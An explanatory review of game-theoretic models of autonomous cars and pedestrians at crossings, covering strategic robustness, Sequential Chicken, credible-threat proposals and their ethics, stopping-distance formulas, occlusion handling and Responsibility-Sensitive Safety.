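Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, planned paths for two, four and eight small aircraft that have to avoid each other without a central controller. Each aircraft plans against a fictitious adversary who takes over the other aircraft's controls and tries to bring the two as close together as possible at each moment. The adversary can depart only a limited amount from the other's planned controls. Because this limit applies to controls and not positions, the adversary can only produce movements that the other aircraft could make.

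In the experiments, each aircraft was a point that could change its velocity instantly, and the plan covered 20 time steps. With a budget of 2, the adversary can move an aircraft by 0.2 units in the first step and by about 0.9 units over all 20. Each plan must therefore allow for a region of possible positions that grows with time.

Qin and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary Nash planner and with a simpler fix, a Nash planner with a heavier penalty for coming close. They measured how far each method moved the paths away from those of the ordinary planner:

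| Method | Head-on | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty | 0.516 | 0.449 |
| Strategically robust | 0.252 | 0.109 |

The heavier penalty pushed the aircraft apart by similar amounts in both scenes, but the robust planner made a change more than twice as large when the aircraft were flying at each other as when they were flying side by side, two units apart. Similarly, a car would slow for a woman stepping towards the kerb but not for a man walking along the far side of the pavement.

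The robust method took between 1.4 and 2 times as long to compute as the ordinary one. Planning for two aircraft on a head-on course took 0.064 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about half a metre. Planning for eight aircraft took almost two seconds, which is too slow for a car three seconds from a crossing. Qin and colleagues used a general-purpose solver, and suggest that dedicated solvers could help extend the method to more complicated kinds of motion.

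Qin and colleagues report planned paths and computing time. They did not test robustness directly by making an aircraft leave its plan and counting collisions. Their method also assumes that all the players move in the same way, place the same value on keeping apart and have the same robustness level. The first assumption fails for a car and a pedestrian, because the pedestrian can stop within a step and the car can't.

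A planner can also replace the fixed budget with a penalty on every deviation, as *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) does. A very high penalty forces the fictitious adversary to copy the other players' planned behaviour, which gives a Nash equilibrium. Lowering the penalty gives the adversary more freedom. A penalty of zero leads to H∞ control, the standard engineering method for designing a controller against worst-case disturbances, provided that a separate penalty on the adversary's actions keeps the problem solvable. The paper builds on the same researchers' earlier *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* and covers both plans fixed in advance and policies that react to events.

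Velasevic and colleagues made other players misbehave in some of their tests. In one, two players jointly steered a simple system towards a target while a random error affected the second player's actions. Across 100,000 simulated runs, making the first player robust lowered its median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and its 95th-percentile cost from 43.7 to 33.0. It also raised the cost in the easy runs, with the 5th percentile rising from 0.07 to 0.65.

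Another test used a network of five players, one in the centre and four around it. When everyone behaved as planned, the central player's cost was 2.45 without robustness and 4.51 with it. When two of the outer players followed the adversary's policy, its cost was 19.70 without robustness and 9.18 with it. On these figures, robustness lowers the central player's average cost only if such attacks occur in more than about one run in six.

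The test closest to road traffic had four vehicles in a single lane, with each follower trying to keep a gap of 20 units to the vehicle ahead. When the vehicles started 5 units apart, the robust followers settled at gaps larger than 20, and the extra margin grew towards the back. Followers with little robustness approached 20 from below. When the vehicles started 20 units apart, the two versions drove identically. No vehicle braked unexpectedly, so the test doesn't measure how much safety the larger gaps add. Lowering the penalty on deviations makes the followers more robust, but the penalty had to stay above about 154 for the problem to be well behaved, which limits robustness in this setting.

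In *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) model very large groups in which each player guards against errors in the group's total behaviour instead of tracking every individual. They tested this on electric cars that choose when to charge, and found that robustness could lower costs for all of them. Their method assumes that no single player noticeably affects the total. That may suit a city's traffic, but not a crossing, where the family's decision depends mostly on one car.

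### Other ways to allow for imperfect players

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. In its common form, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. It suits descriptive work because road users depart from Nash play. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* reports such departures in a comparison of four game-theoretic models.

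A family that can see what the car is doing and follows this rule with λ = 0.05 steps out in front of a full-speed car about 0.7% of the time and in front of a decelerating car about 39% of the time, because it loses much less from the second mistake. Quantal response captures this difference, but the ambiguity set leaves it out, since a strategically robust car allows for the same deviation, up to ε, whichever action it takes. However, quantal response doesn't protect the car if the family's λ differs from the assumed one, which is why Lanzetti and colleagues object to it.

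In a Bayesian game, a framework John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, the car would assign probabilities to different types of family. Suppose that a fraction *c* of families are careless and always cross, while the rest respond sensibly. If the sensible ones wait, the car switches at the same two thresholds as before, with *c* in place of ε. However, the Bayesian car needs the actual share of careless families, while the robust car needs only an upper limit on it. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that in practice the sources of uncertainty are too numerous and interconnected to model individually.

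Ganzfried's safe equilibrium (2023) assumes that the opponent behaves rationally with a set probability and adversarially otherwise. Lanzetti and colleagues object that this can't protect a player against out-of-equilibrium play, but it appears to do so in the crossing game. If a rational family waits and an adversarial one crosses, a 5% chance of an adversary makes the car plan for a 5% chance of crossing, as ε = 0.05 does. The two approaches differ when the family is expected to mix. If it is expected to cross half the time, and ε and the chance of an adversary are both 0.2, the robust car plans for crossing probabilities between 30% and 70%, and the safe-equilibrium car for those between 40% and 60%.

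So three of these methods give the same driving rule for a car that expects a family to wait. At this crossing, strategic robustness is distinctive in how it accounts for the family's behavior.

### Who sets ε?

For the car, a manufacturer or a regulator could set ε as the highest share of people they expect to step out unexpectedly. With the payoffs in the table, they wouldn't need to be precise, because any value from about 0.022 to 0.64 leads the car to decelerate. That convenience depends on the small penalties for a crash. Here are the thresholds when both players' crash penalties are 10 or 100 times larger:

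| Crash penalties | Car starts to decelerate | Family stops trusting a stopping car | Car starts to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 2.2% | 10% | 64% |
| 10 times larger | 0.22% | 1.1% | 15% |
| 100 times larger | 0.022% | 0.11% | 1.8% |

Decelerate and wait is the only equilibrium for values of ε between the last two columns. In the bottom row that range is about 0.11% to 1.8%, so an ε of 5%, which looks modest in the original game, leads to gridlock. Choosing a value within the range is also harder. To be 95% confident that fewer than one family in a thousand steps out unexpectedly, a manufacturer would need to watch about 3,000 encounters in which none did, and it would need separate figures for schools, bars and bus stops. A robustness level is therefore meaningful only for a given crash penalty, and whoever chooses one has to know the other.

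The family's ε is harder to justify, because designers cannot set a pedestrian's robustness level. The car's ε concerns how often people step out, while the family's concerns how often a car that is expected to stop drives on, so there is no reason for them to be equal.

Lanzetti and colleagues note that their results extend to players with different levels. If the car's level is 0.2 and the family trusts the car completely, so that the family's level is 0, decelerate and wait is still an equilibrium, but so is stop and cross. Stop and cross remains an equilibrium whatever the car's level is, as long as the family's level is below 0.10. The finding that decelerate and wait is the only equilibrium from 0.11 to 0.65 therefore depends entirely on the family's distrust.

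If the family does trust the car, the coordination problem returns. The car may decelerate because it expects the family to wait, while the family walks out because it expects the car to stop. They then collide at reduced speed, with payoffs of −5 and −10. The car's robustness makes the crash less severe than at full speed, but neither side knows which equilibrium the other is playing.

Raising the car's level above 0.64 while the family's stays at 0 removes this conflict, because the car then stops and the family crosses. There is no gridlock, since that happens only when both sides are cautious. Some pedestrians are cautious in this way, as many participants were in parts of the virtual-reality experiment by Camara et al. However, a family that has watched car after car stop has less and less reason to allow for a 10% chance that the next one won't.

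## Repeated encounters: what happens when the car always yields

In the crossing game of Lanzetti and colleagues, the family should cross once it is more than 90% sure that the car will stop. Suppose the family starts with no idea how likely cars are to stop and follows Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next car fails to stop, after *n* cars have all stopped, at 1/(*n* + 2). The family will then cross after watching nine cars stop. If its loss from a crash were ten times larger, it would need to watch ninety, which would take a commuter who crosses four times a day about a month.

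### Crosswalk chicken

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, asked how a city would change if pedestrians were confident that cars would yield. He argues that on most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose than the driver, who may be drunk or distracted. Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that his model also relies on local habits to determine which of Chicken's equilibria a street ends up in.

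He then replaces the driver with a car that obeys the law, avoids risk and never gets distracted, and he assumes that pedestrians know this. If the car has enough room to brake, the pedestrian's best response is always to cross, and the car's is to stop.

Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, model a car that always yields as a "No Chicken" game. They give the pedestrian the same payoff for going whichever action the car takes, reasoning that a car programmed to stop can't hit her. Going is then always better for her than waiting, and in the only equilibrium she goes and the car stops. Ordinary payoffs, which score a collision below a safe crossing, lead to the same result if the car has to reveal its strategy first. In Lanzetti and colleagues' table, a car that everyone knows will stop gets 0 from each encounter, because every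 family crosses, while one that everyone knows will keep its speed gets 10 from each family that responds sensibly.

The car needs room to brake, which limits how far a pedestrian can exploit its yielding. In one model by Michieli and Badia, the pedestrian moves first and needs 2.67 seconds to cross a lane, and the car can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. By their formulas, if a car travelling at 30 km/h is more than about 22 metres away, she can cross without making it brake. Between 13 and 22 metres she crosses and the car has to brake, and below 13 metres she stays on the kerb. With a human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react, she can make the car brake only when it is between about 20 and 22 metres away. The autonomous car's quicker reactions make it safer, but they also give pedestrians more chances to hold it up.

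Millard-Ball expects driving in dense city centres to slow down and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three outcomes he considers possible. Cities may let pedestrians take over the centre and have cars drop passengers at its edge. They may put up fences and fine jaywalkers, who would also bear most of the liability for collisions. Or people may keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still win at Chicken and arrive sooner.

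The slowdown depends heavily on how many people want to cross. Suppose they step out at random, at an average rate of *r* per second, and each blocks the car's lane for four seconds. A car that has just stopped for one of them waits an average of (exp(4*r*) − 1)/*r* seconds for the lane to clear.

| People stepping out | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One every ten seconds | 5 seconds |
| One every two seconds | 13 seconds |
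| One a second | 54 seconds |
| Two a second | 25 minutes |

A car that always yields loses a few seconds on a quiet street, but outside a railway station at rush hour it could be stuck until the crowd thins. A human driver there would edge forward until somebody gave way.

### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists call this kind of paralysis the freezing robot problem, a name from a 2010 paper by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause on robots in dense crowds. In such a crowd, a planner that forecasts each person's path separately may judge every way forward unsafe, so the robot stands still. People get through because they make room for each other, and Trautman and Krause proposed planning on the assumption that they would make room for the robot too.

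Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, use "freezing" for a car that can't move because pedestrians have learned that it always stops. This kind of freezing needs a different solution, because the car can't count on people to make room once they know they don't have to.

There is some evidence that people learn that a vehicle will always yield. In trials in La Rochelle and Trikala, autonomous minibuses stopped whenever someone stepped in front of them. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that some pedestrians blocked the buses for fun while commuters sat inside. *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) reports that the deliberate blocking began after a few days and happened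 about once every three hours. At that rate it is a nuisance, but far from enough to stop the service. The trials give little evidence of what would happen in a city where every car always yields and everyone knows it.

### Sequential Chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) extended the game of Chicken to many turns so that a car could negotiate instead of always giving way. In Sequential Chicken, the car and the pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. On every turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can see each other's positions but can't signal in any other way or steer aside.

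A player who gets through after *T* turns loses *T* × U_time, where U_time is the value of one turn of travel time. If the players collide, each loses U_crash. Dividing U_crash by the value of one second of travel time gives the loss from a crash in seconds.

Write *v*(*y*, *x*) for the payoffs the two can expect when the car is *y* squares from the collision point and the pedestrian is *x* squares from it. One turn later, they are in one of four positions:

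| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
| **Car fast** | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

The value *v*(*y*, *x*) is the pair of expected payoffs in an equilibrium of this table. Each entry is for a position nearer the collision point, so a computer can start from the final positions, where the payoffs are known, and work backwards.

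Many of these tables have several equilibria, and the car has to pick one. Under the rule Camara and colleagues explain in their 2020 chapter, the computer starts from an equal mixture of the reasonable equilibria. It then runs fictitious play until the strategies settle, with each player repeatedly choosing the best response to the other's average behaviour so far. Two players with the same payoffs end up in a mixed equilibrium, with some chance that both go.

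A one-turn game, far simpler than the published model, illustrates why. Suppose a player loses 1 second by yielding, nothing by going if the other yields, and *C* seconds in a crash. As in plain Chicken, each player randomises only if it would lose the same time on average by going as by yielding, so each goes with probability 1/*C*.

| Crash cost *C* | Each side goes | Both go and collide |
|---|---|---|
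| 3 seconds | 33% | 11% |
| 100 seconds | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 seconds | 0.01% | 0.000001% |

In a laboratory game where nobody could get hurt, people behaved as if a crash were only about as bad as a 3-second delay.

More turns change the picture. Suppose each turn lasts two seconds, so that going slow once costs a second. A crash costs 100 seconds, and a lead of one square is enough to pass safely. If the two players are level, the recursion gives these results:

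| Squares from the collision point | Chance that each goes slow | Chance of an eventual collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 38% | 1% |
| 5 | 58% | 8% |
| 2 | 66% | 33% |

At a distance, neither player gives up a second to avoid a crash that will probably not happen. Yielding becomes more likely as they approach, because there are fewer turns left in which one of them might fall behind. (On the very last square the chance drops to about a half, since two players who both go slow there collide as well.)

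These players collide far more often than in the one-turn game with the same crash cost. That game ends if both yield, but here two players who both slow down are still level and closer to the collision point. Camara, Romano and colleagues write that two polite road users "can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones". Even with an infinite crash cost, two players who are level at ten squares would collide once in 144 encounters, since only chance can put one ahead. If one player starts a square ahead, the two never collide in this version, so the figures describe only the worst-timed encounters.

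Much of that risk exists because the players can slow down but can't stop. Camara, Dickinson and Fox explain that a stop could last forever, while the mathematics requires every encounter to end. Sequential Chicken therefore deliberately leaves out the security strategy. In most of the researchers' virtual-reality tests, the car drove at 30 km/h and slowed to no less than 15 km/h.

The model also leaves out the freeze, since a car that always goes slow still reaches its destination, at half speed. Camara and Fox present the model as a solution to the freezing robot problem and claim that a car which always yields would make no progress. That is plausible on a crowded street, but it depends on what happens when a car stops for a stream of people, which the model doesn't cover.

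### The case for a small threat

Fox and colleagues found that when position is the only signal, optimal play by both sides must include some chance of a collision. Camara and Fox argue from this that a car may need to maintain a credible threat, meaning a small chance that it won't yield. Most pedestrians would then give way often enough for the car to get through. Human drivers already make such threats, for instance by keeping their speed or even accelerating towards someone who is about to step out.

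In the one-turn game, this threat doesn't help the car. In equilibrium the car loses one second on average, the same as if it always yielded, and the pedestrian also loses a second, when she would have lost nothing if the car always yielded. The threat helps only if a side loses less time by yielding when the other side yields too. A car that slows down, sees the pedestrian wait and speeds up again might lose only 0.2 seconds. If the same is true for her and a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds, each side goes about 0.2% of the time, and the car's average loss falls from 1 second to 0.2. They collide in about four encounters in a million. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each meeting fifty pedestrians a day, would hit someone about every five days.

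A real crash is much worse than losing 100 seconds. Camara and colleagues say in their 2018 study that it usually costs millions of times as much as a second of commuting time. With a crash cost of a million seconds, each side would go once in five million encounters, and the car would save the same 0.8 seconds. Nobody would need to program a threat that small, because a car whose sensors or brakes fail once in a million encounters already gives a pedestrian with that crash cost reason to wait. One reason people step out anyway is that they can first watch the car slow down, which removes most of the danger.

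The outcome also depends on who loses more in a crash. When Camara and Fox made a crash worse for one player relative to the other, that player yielded more often. They remark that buying a heavy SUV can be rational for someone in a hurry, because other people get out of its way, and suggest taxes to discourage such purchases.

The rule for picking an equilibrium can produce this effect even in the one-turn game. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100 seconds for the car and 1,000 for the pedestrian, and fictitious play starts from an equal mixture of the game's three equilibria. Both sides yield at first, because each expects the other to go about a third of the time. Those expectations fall as they keep yielding. The car starts to go once it expects her to go less than 1% of the time, while she would go only if she expected the car to go less than 0.1% of the time. The car reaches its threshold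 first, and from then on she always waits. The manufacturer can therefore decide who waits by choosing the car's crash penalty, since at 2,000 seconds the car would always yield instead.

### Discomfort instead of danger

Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution" and propose a smaller, more frequent penalty instead. In the one-turn game, a 1% chance of a crash that the pedestrian would give up 100 seconds to avoid offsets the second she saves by going. A 50% chance of a fright that she would give up two seconds to avoid has the same effect, and the car doesn't have to hit anyone.

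The fright would come from a car that passes uncomfortably close. Camara and Fox start from proxemics, the study of personal space, in which the anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished an intimate zone (up to 0.45 metres), a personal zone (to 1.2 metres), a social zone (to 3.6 metres) and a public zone beyond that. They then calculate two distances for an approaching car:

*d*_crash = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*) and *d*_escape = *vw*/*u*,

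where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, *g* gravity, *w* the car's width and *u* the pedestrian's walking speed. Closer than *d*_crash, nobody can prevent a collision. Beyond *d*_escape, she can get clear by herself. In between is the trust zone, where the car can still stop but she can't get out of the way. For a car at 30 km/h that reacts in 0.2 seconds on a dry road, the trust zone runs from about 7 to 11 metres.

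When the vehicle moved at walking pace, the calculated trust zone matched Hall's social zone to within 4%. Camara and Fox think this suggests that people feel uncomfortable where their safety depends on someone else's decision. They also developed a way to estimate this discomfort from recorded encounters, using distances, speeds and whether the pedestrian crossed.

Researchers have built a small vehicle from a mobility scooter to test with people the idea of deterring pedestrians with close passes. A close pass can deter only someone who notices it, which leaves out many of the people for whom the car should stop, such as a blind pedestrian or a child chasing a ball. It also leaves less room for error if a pedestrian stumbles, so some risk of injury remains.

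Camara and Fox note that a court might treat a collision caused by a deliberate programming choice as premeditated, which could make a death murder instead of manslaughter. They know of almost no precedent for engineers building a system that deliberately harms members of the public, even to benefit more people. The legal position is difficult even without injuries. The UK Law Commission considered smaller penalties in a 2019 study, but Camara and Fox regard their legal status as still unclear. Their closest comparison is the 2014 controversy over Facebook, which showed some users sad news without their consent as part of an experiment. Other proposals include horns, water jets and publicly displaying offenders' pictures.

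A manufacturer that programmed its cars to frighten pedestrians would apply that policy to everyone who meets them, including many people who had no intention of exploiting the car. Drivers also impose such discomfort every day, but a driver who frightens a pedestrian makes one bad decision.

### Pedestrians who don't know what is coming

Millard-Ball's argument assumes that the pedestrian knows the car will stop. Harsanyi's Bayesian games allow for doubt about this. In Michieli and Badia's Bayesian game, a cyclist at a zebra crossing can yield, ride across or dismount and walk, and chance decides whether the approaching vehicle is autonomous. Under their payoffs, an autonomous vehicle does best to stop whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides across. With a human driver, both sides randomise. The cyclist rides across about 6% of the time and the driver keeps going about 3% of the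 time, so roughly one encounter in 590 ends in a collision.

In a million simulated encounters, collisions became rarer as the share of autonomous vehicles rose. This result was almost inevitable, because Michieli and Badia assume that the cyclist can recognise an autonomous vehicle, and encounters with one never end in a collision.

*Expectation vs. Reality* rejects this assumption as unrealistic. Dropping it makes a large difference. With the same payoffs, suppose the cyclist can't tell the vehicles apart and human drivers always keep going. Riding across is then worthwhile only if more than about 97% of vehicles are autonomous. Below that share, the cyclist waits for everyone, so a few human drivers are enough to protect all the autonomous cars from exploitation. (In this model the autonomous car still stops for a waiting cyclist, because Michieli and Badia gave it a higher payoff for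 stopping than for driving past.)

An autonomous car that looks like any other is harder to exploit than one that people recognise by its sensors. But people used to cars that stop may step out in front of one that doesn't. In simulations reported in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, inconsistencies between autonomous and human-driven cars could lead to more crashes during the transition to autonomous cars.

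Yoo and Slavkovik propose creating such doubt on purpose. Manufacturers would sell two types of car, one that gives priority to people outside it and one that gives priority to its passengers. Pedestrians would know that both exist but not which one is approaching. If *c* is the pedestrian's payoff for crossing in front of a car that yields, *e* her payoff for waiting and *a* her payoff in a collision, she will cross only if the share of yielding cars is at least

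(*e* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

With the family's payoffs from Lanzetti and colleagues' table, this comes to 90%, the same level of confidence as before. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest that policymakers might keep the share of yielding cars just below 100%.

This is a credible threat on a larger scale, because the cars that protect their passengers would rather hit the pedestrian than stop. In the paper's example, they get −0.1 for a collision and −0.2 for yielding. When 95% of cars yield, there are two equilibria. In one the pedestrian waits for every car, and in the other she crosses and one crossing in twenty ends in a collision. Yoo and Slavkovik explain that this behaviour applies to dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, and that in normal traffic these cars would yield at marked crosswalks. If so, pedestrians have little reason to fear them in normal traffic.

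### Fines and unease

The threat can also come from the law. Michieli and Badia test a rule under which cyclists no longer have priority and pay a fine worth 15 points for crossing in front of an autonomous car. In the only equilibrium, the cyclist yields and the car goes. The fine alone doesn't produce this result, because it only lowers the payoff for riding across from 20 to 5, still more than the original payoff of 3 for waiting in front of a stopped car. Michieli and Badia also raise the payoff for waiting to 15, on the grounds that it is now the correct behaviour. Their model assumes that every offender pays, which would need cameras or police at every kerb.

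*Expectation vs. Reality* models the crossing as a psychological game, in which payoffs depend on what the players expect of each other as well as on what they do. The car can slow down or keep its speed, and the pedestrian's own fear of being caught deters her from jaywalking. The model represents this fear as a penalty for jaywalking equal to *μ* times the probability with which she is expected to cross.

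In one equilibrium at *μ* = 2, the car slows three-quarters of the time and the pedestrian crosses half the time, so in one encounter in eight she walks out in front of a car that hasn't slowed. At *μ* = 5, the only equilibrium is for the car to keep its speed and for her to wait. The payoffs imply that she never crosses in equilibrium once *μ* exceeds 4. The game has no separate penalty for a collision, and its numbers are illustrative, so a planner can't use it to measure how uneasy real pedestrians are.

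A longer version of the game repeats the encounter up to ten times. Two counters track how often the car has slowed and how often the pedestrian has waited, and both affect the payoffs. An attention coefficient sets the chance that each observation registers. In simulations that chose among the equilibria at random, the pedestrian crossed less often and the car slowed less often when the players were more attentive. Millard-Ball instead predicts that experience will teach pedestrians to step out. The car in his model yields regardless of what people have done before, whereas the car in this game has more reason to keep its speed when people have been waiting.

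## Braking rules that hold whatever the pedestrian does

An autonomous car must be able to stop for a pedestrian who steps out, even if it is programmed to give way only rarely. A full stop is its security strategy in the payoff table, but on the road it can use that strategy only if it starts braking early enough.

### Stopping distance

Braking starts with a delay, because the sensors have to detect the person, the planner has to react and the brakes have to take hold. For a car at speed *v* with a delay of *t* seconds, the stopping distance is the *d*_crash of Camara and Fox, with the car's deceleration *a* in place of *μg*:

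*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 13.4 m/s (30 mph), a car with a half-second delay travels 6.7 metres before its brakes act. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², takes another 11.2 metres, for a total of about 18 metres. At 4 m/s², the total is about 29 metres.

The car approaching the woman at the kerb at 30 km/h can stop in 8.5 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². It is 25 metres away, so it can hold its speed for another two seconds and still stop in front of her. The payoff table leaves out this option of keeping speed and braking only if she steps out. Once the car is within 8.5 metres of her, it can no longer stop in time if she does.

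A planner can also solve the formula for speed:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

If a person could step out 10 metres ahead, the highest speed that still allows a stop is about 9.3 m/s (33 km/h) with braking at 8 m/s², and 7.2 m/s with braking at 4 m/s². Here is what happens to faster cars that brake at 8 m/s² when someone steps out at that distance:

| Speed when the person steps out | Speed on reaching the person |
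|---|---|
| 9.3 m/s | 0 |
| 10 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| 11 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 12 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 13.4 m/s | 11.3 m/s |

Slowing by 4 m/s beforehand reduces the impact speed by 11 m/s, because the fastest car travels two-thirds of the 10 metres before it starts braking. Slowing early also causes little delay. A car that slows from 13.4 to 9.3 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s², then speeds up again at the same rate, loses about 0.6 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds plus any waiting time if it stops completely. Slowing may encourage the person to step out, as in the crossing game, but a car at 9.3 m/s can stop if they do.

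### The worst case as a pursuit

Planning for anything the pedestrian might do means treating her as an opponent. The classic model is Isaacs's taxi-driver problem of 1951, now best known as the homicidal chauffeur game. A driver chases a pedestrian around an endless car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) describes a zero-sum version, in which the driver tries to minimise the time to capture and the pedestrian tries to maximise it.

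Whether the driver can always win depends on two ratios. If *s* is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, the driver can force a capture from any starting position when the capture radius, divided by the turning radius, exceeds

√(1 − *s*²) + *s* arcsin(*s*) − 1.

For a car at 30 km/h and a person running at 2.7 m/s, this comes to 0.053. With a minimum turning radius of 9 metres at that speed, the driver wins if coming within half a metre counts as a hit. The pedestrian may dodge the first pass, but the driver can drive off, turn around and try again.

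*On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* models a pedestrian who pursues the car, trying to get hit, while the car tries to escape. Hardly anyone behaves like this, but a car that can escape such a pedestrian can also avoid one who is merely careless.

In such a game, the pursuer can force a collision from some situations, and the evader can escape from the rest. Reachability analysis computes the boundary between them. *HJRNO* (2025) defines the "backward reachable tube" as the set of starting states from which the pursuer can guarantee a collision whatever the evader does. A car that starts outside this set can stay outside it by taking the evasive action whenever it reaches the edge.

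For a car on a straight road, the edge is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the woman stands *w* metres to the side of the car's path and can move at most *u* metres per second, so she needs *w*/*u* seconds to get in front of it. If the car is close enough, its front passes her line before she arrives. If it is far enough away, it can stop short of her. She can force a frontal collision only if the car is somewhere in between, too close to stop and too far away to pass first. Setting the two distances equal shows that no such zone exists when

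*v* ≤ 2*a*(*w*/*u* − *t*).

If a pedestrian is 2 metres from the car's path and never moves faster than 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, the car can pass at up to 12 m/s with braking at 8 m/s² and a half-second delay. A car at 30 km/h can therefore drive past her without slowing, and she can't get in front of it however she times her step. If she might run at 2.7 m/s, the limit falls to 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). If she only walks but the car brakes at 4 m/s², the limit is 6 m/s. A worst-case rule can therefore allow or prevent normal driving, depending on the pedestrian speed and braking that engineers assume.

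When steering and changing speeds are included, the sets become too complicated to work out by hand. *HJRNO* approximates them with a neural network, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling. Both papers use a chase between two vehicles as a test case, which is closer to air traffic than to a pedestrian crossing.

Many planners simply compute everywhere the pedestrian could be over the next few seconds and keep the car out of that area. In three seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 4.8 metres, which usually includes the car's lane. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a zebra crossing where neither of two autonomous cars can proceed because the computed area is far too large. The paper instead builds smaller areas from recordings of pedestrians in the same mode of behaviour. The safety guarantee then covers only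 people who move like those in the recordings.

*SanDRA* (2025) describes a planner that relies on a language model for driving decisions. The planner predicts the most likely paths of other road users to help it interact with them, and checks safety against every movement they could legally make. It always keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre available, but this guarantee only covers behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules, so it may not cover a person who crosses illegally.

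### People the car can't see

A child behind a parked van becomes visible only when stepping out. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) assumed that someone intending to cross stands in every hidden space large enough for a person. They calculated the highest speed from which the car could still stop, using a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a delay of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s².

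In the first example, a car on a 50 km/h road passes one metre from a large recreational vehicle. The car has to start slowing about 20 metres before reaching the vehicle, and its safe speed limit briefly falls below 1 m/s. A pedestrian hidden by the vehicle needs 0.6 seconds to get in front of the car, which is less than the car's delay. The car therefore can't rely on passing first at any speed, and it has to be able to stop until its sensors can see around the vehicle.

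More space to the side allows a much higher speed. With three metres to spare, the same person needs 1.9 seconds to reach the car's path, and the formula above allows about 11 m/s. Graubohm and colleagues find that the speed limit has little or no effect at large distances. Sensors at the car's front corners also help, because they can detect a pedestrian beyond a tall parked vehicle sooner than sensors on the roof or windscreen.

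In a second simulation, on a road with a 30 km/h limit, oncoming traffic forces the car to pass three parked recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare. With no rule for hidden people, the trip takes 16.8 seconds. Under the example assumptions it takes 29.1 seconds, the car's limit falls to 0.46 m/s, and the car brakes uncomfortably at each parked vehicle. Under extreme assumptions, with very slow reactions, black ice and people running as fast as sprinters, the trip takes 76 seconds.

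These braking rules still don't protect everyone. A child could run instead of walking, or jump out of a parked vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that streets could be redesigned to remove hiding places beside the road, or the public could accept that some of these collisions will continue. They argue that developers shouldn't make that decision alone.

Better planning can recover some of the lost time. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, use reachability analysis to track where hidden road users could be as the car moves. Their planner also accounts for what the car may see next, including that it may see nobody. If the car will get a clear view behind the van while it can still stop, it doesn't need to slow as much now. They report that in a simulated scenario the car drove less cautiously and was still guaranteed to avoid a collision.

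*OcclusionCBF* (2026) presents a filter that engineers could add to any controller. The filter checks whether a backup manoeuvre would avoid every place a hidden obstacle could reach, and corrects the controller's commands to keep that manoeuvre safe. Neither method can give the car more than 0.6 seconds' notice of a person who steps out one metre from its path.

### Limiting the worst case to reasonable behaviour

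A car that planned for someone to sprint out from behind every van would hardly move, so engineers limit the worst case to behaviour they think a driver should expect. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. The car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must be careful where visibility is limited. Right of way "is given, not taken", and a car that can avoid an accident without causing another one must do so.

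RSS turns each of these into distances and required responses. When a distance becomes unsafe, the car has a fixed response time, after which it must brake at a set rate or harder. The safe distance is long enough for this to prevent a collision, so a car that starts in a safe situation returns to one or stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this argument to each dangerous moment in turn to prove that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules.

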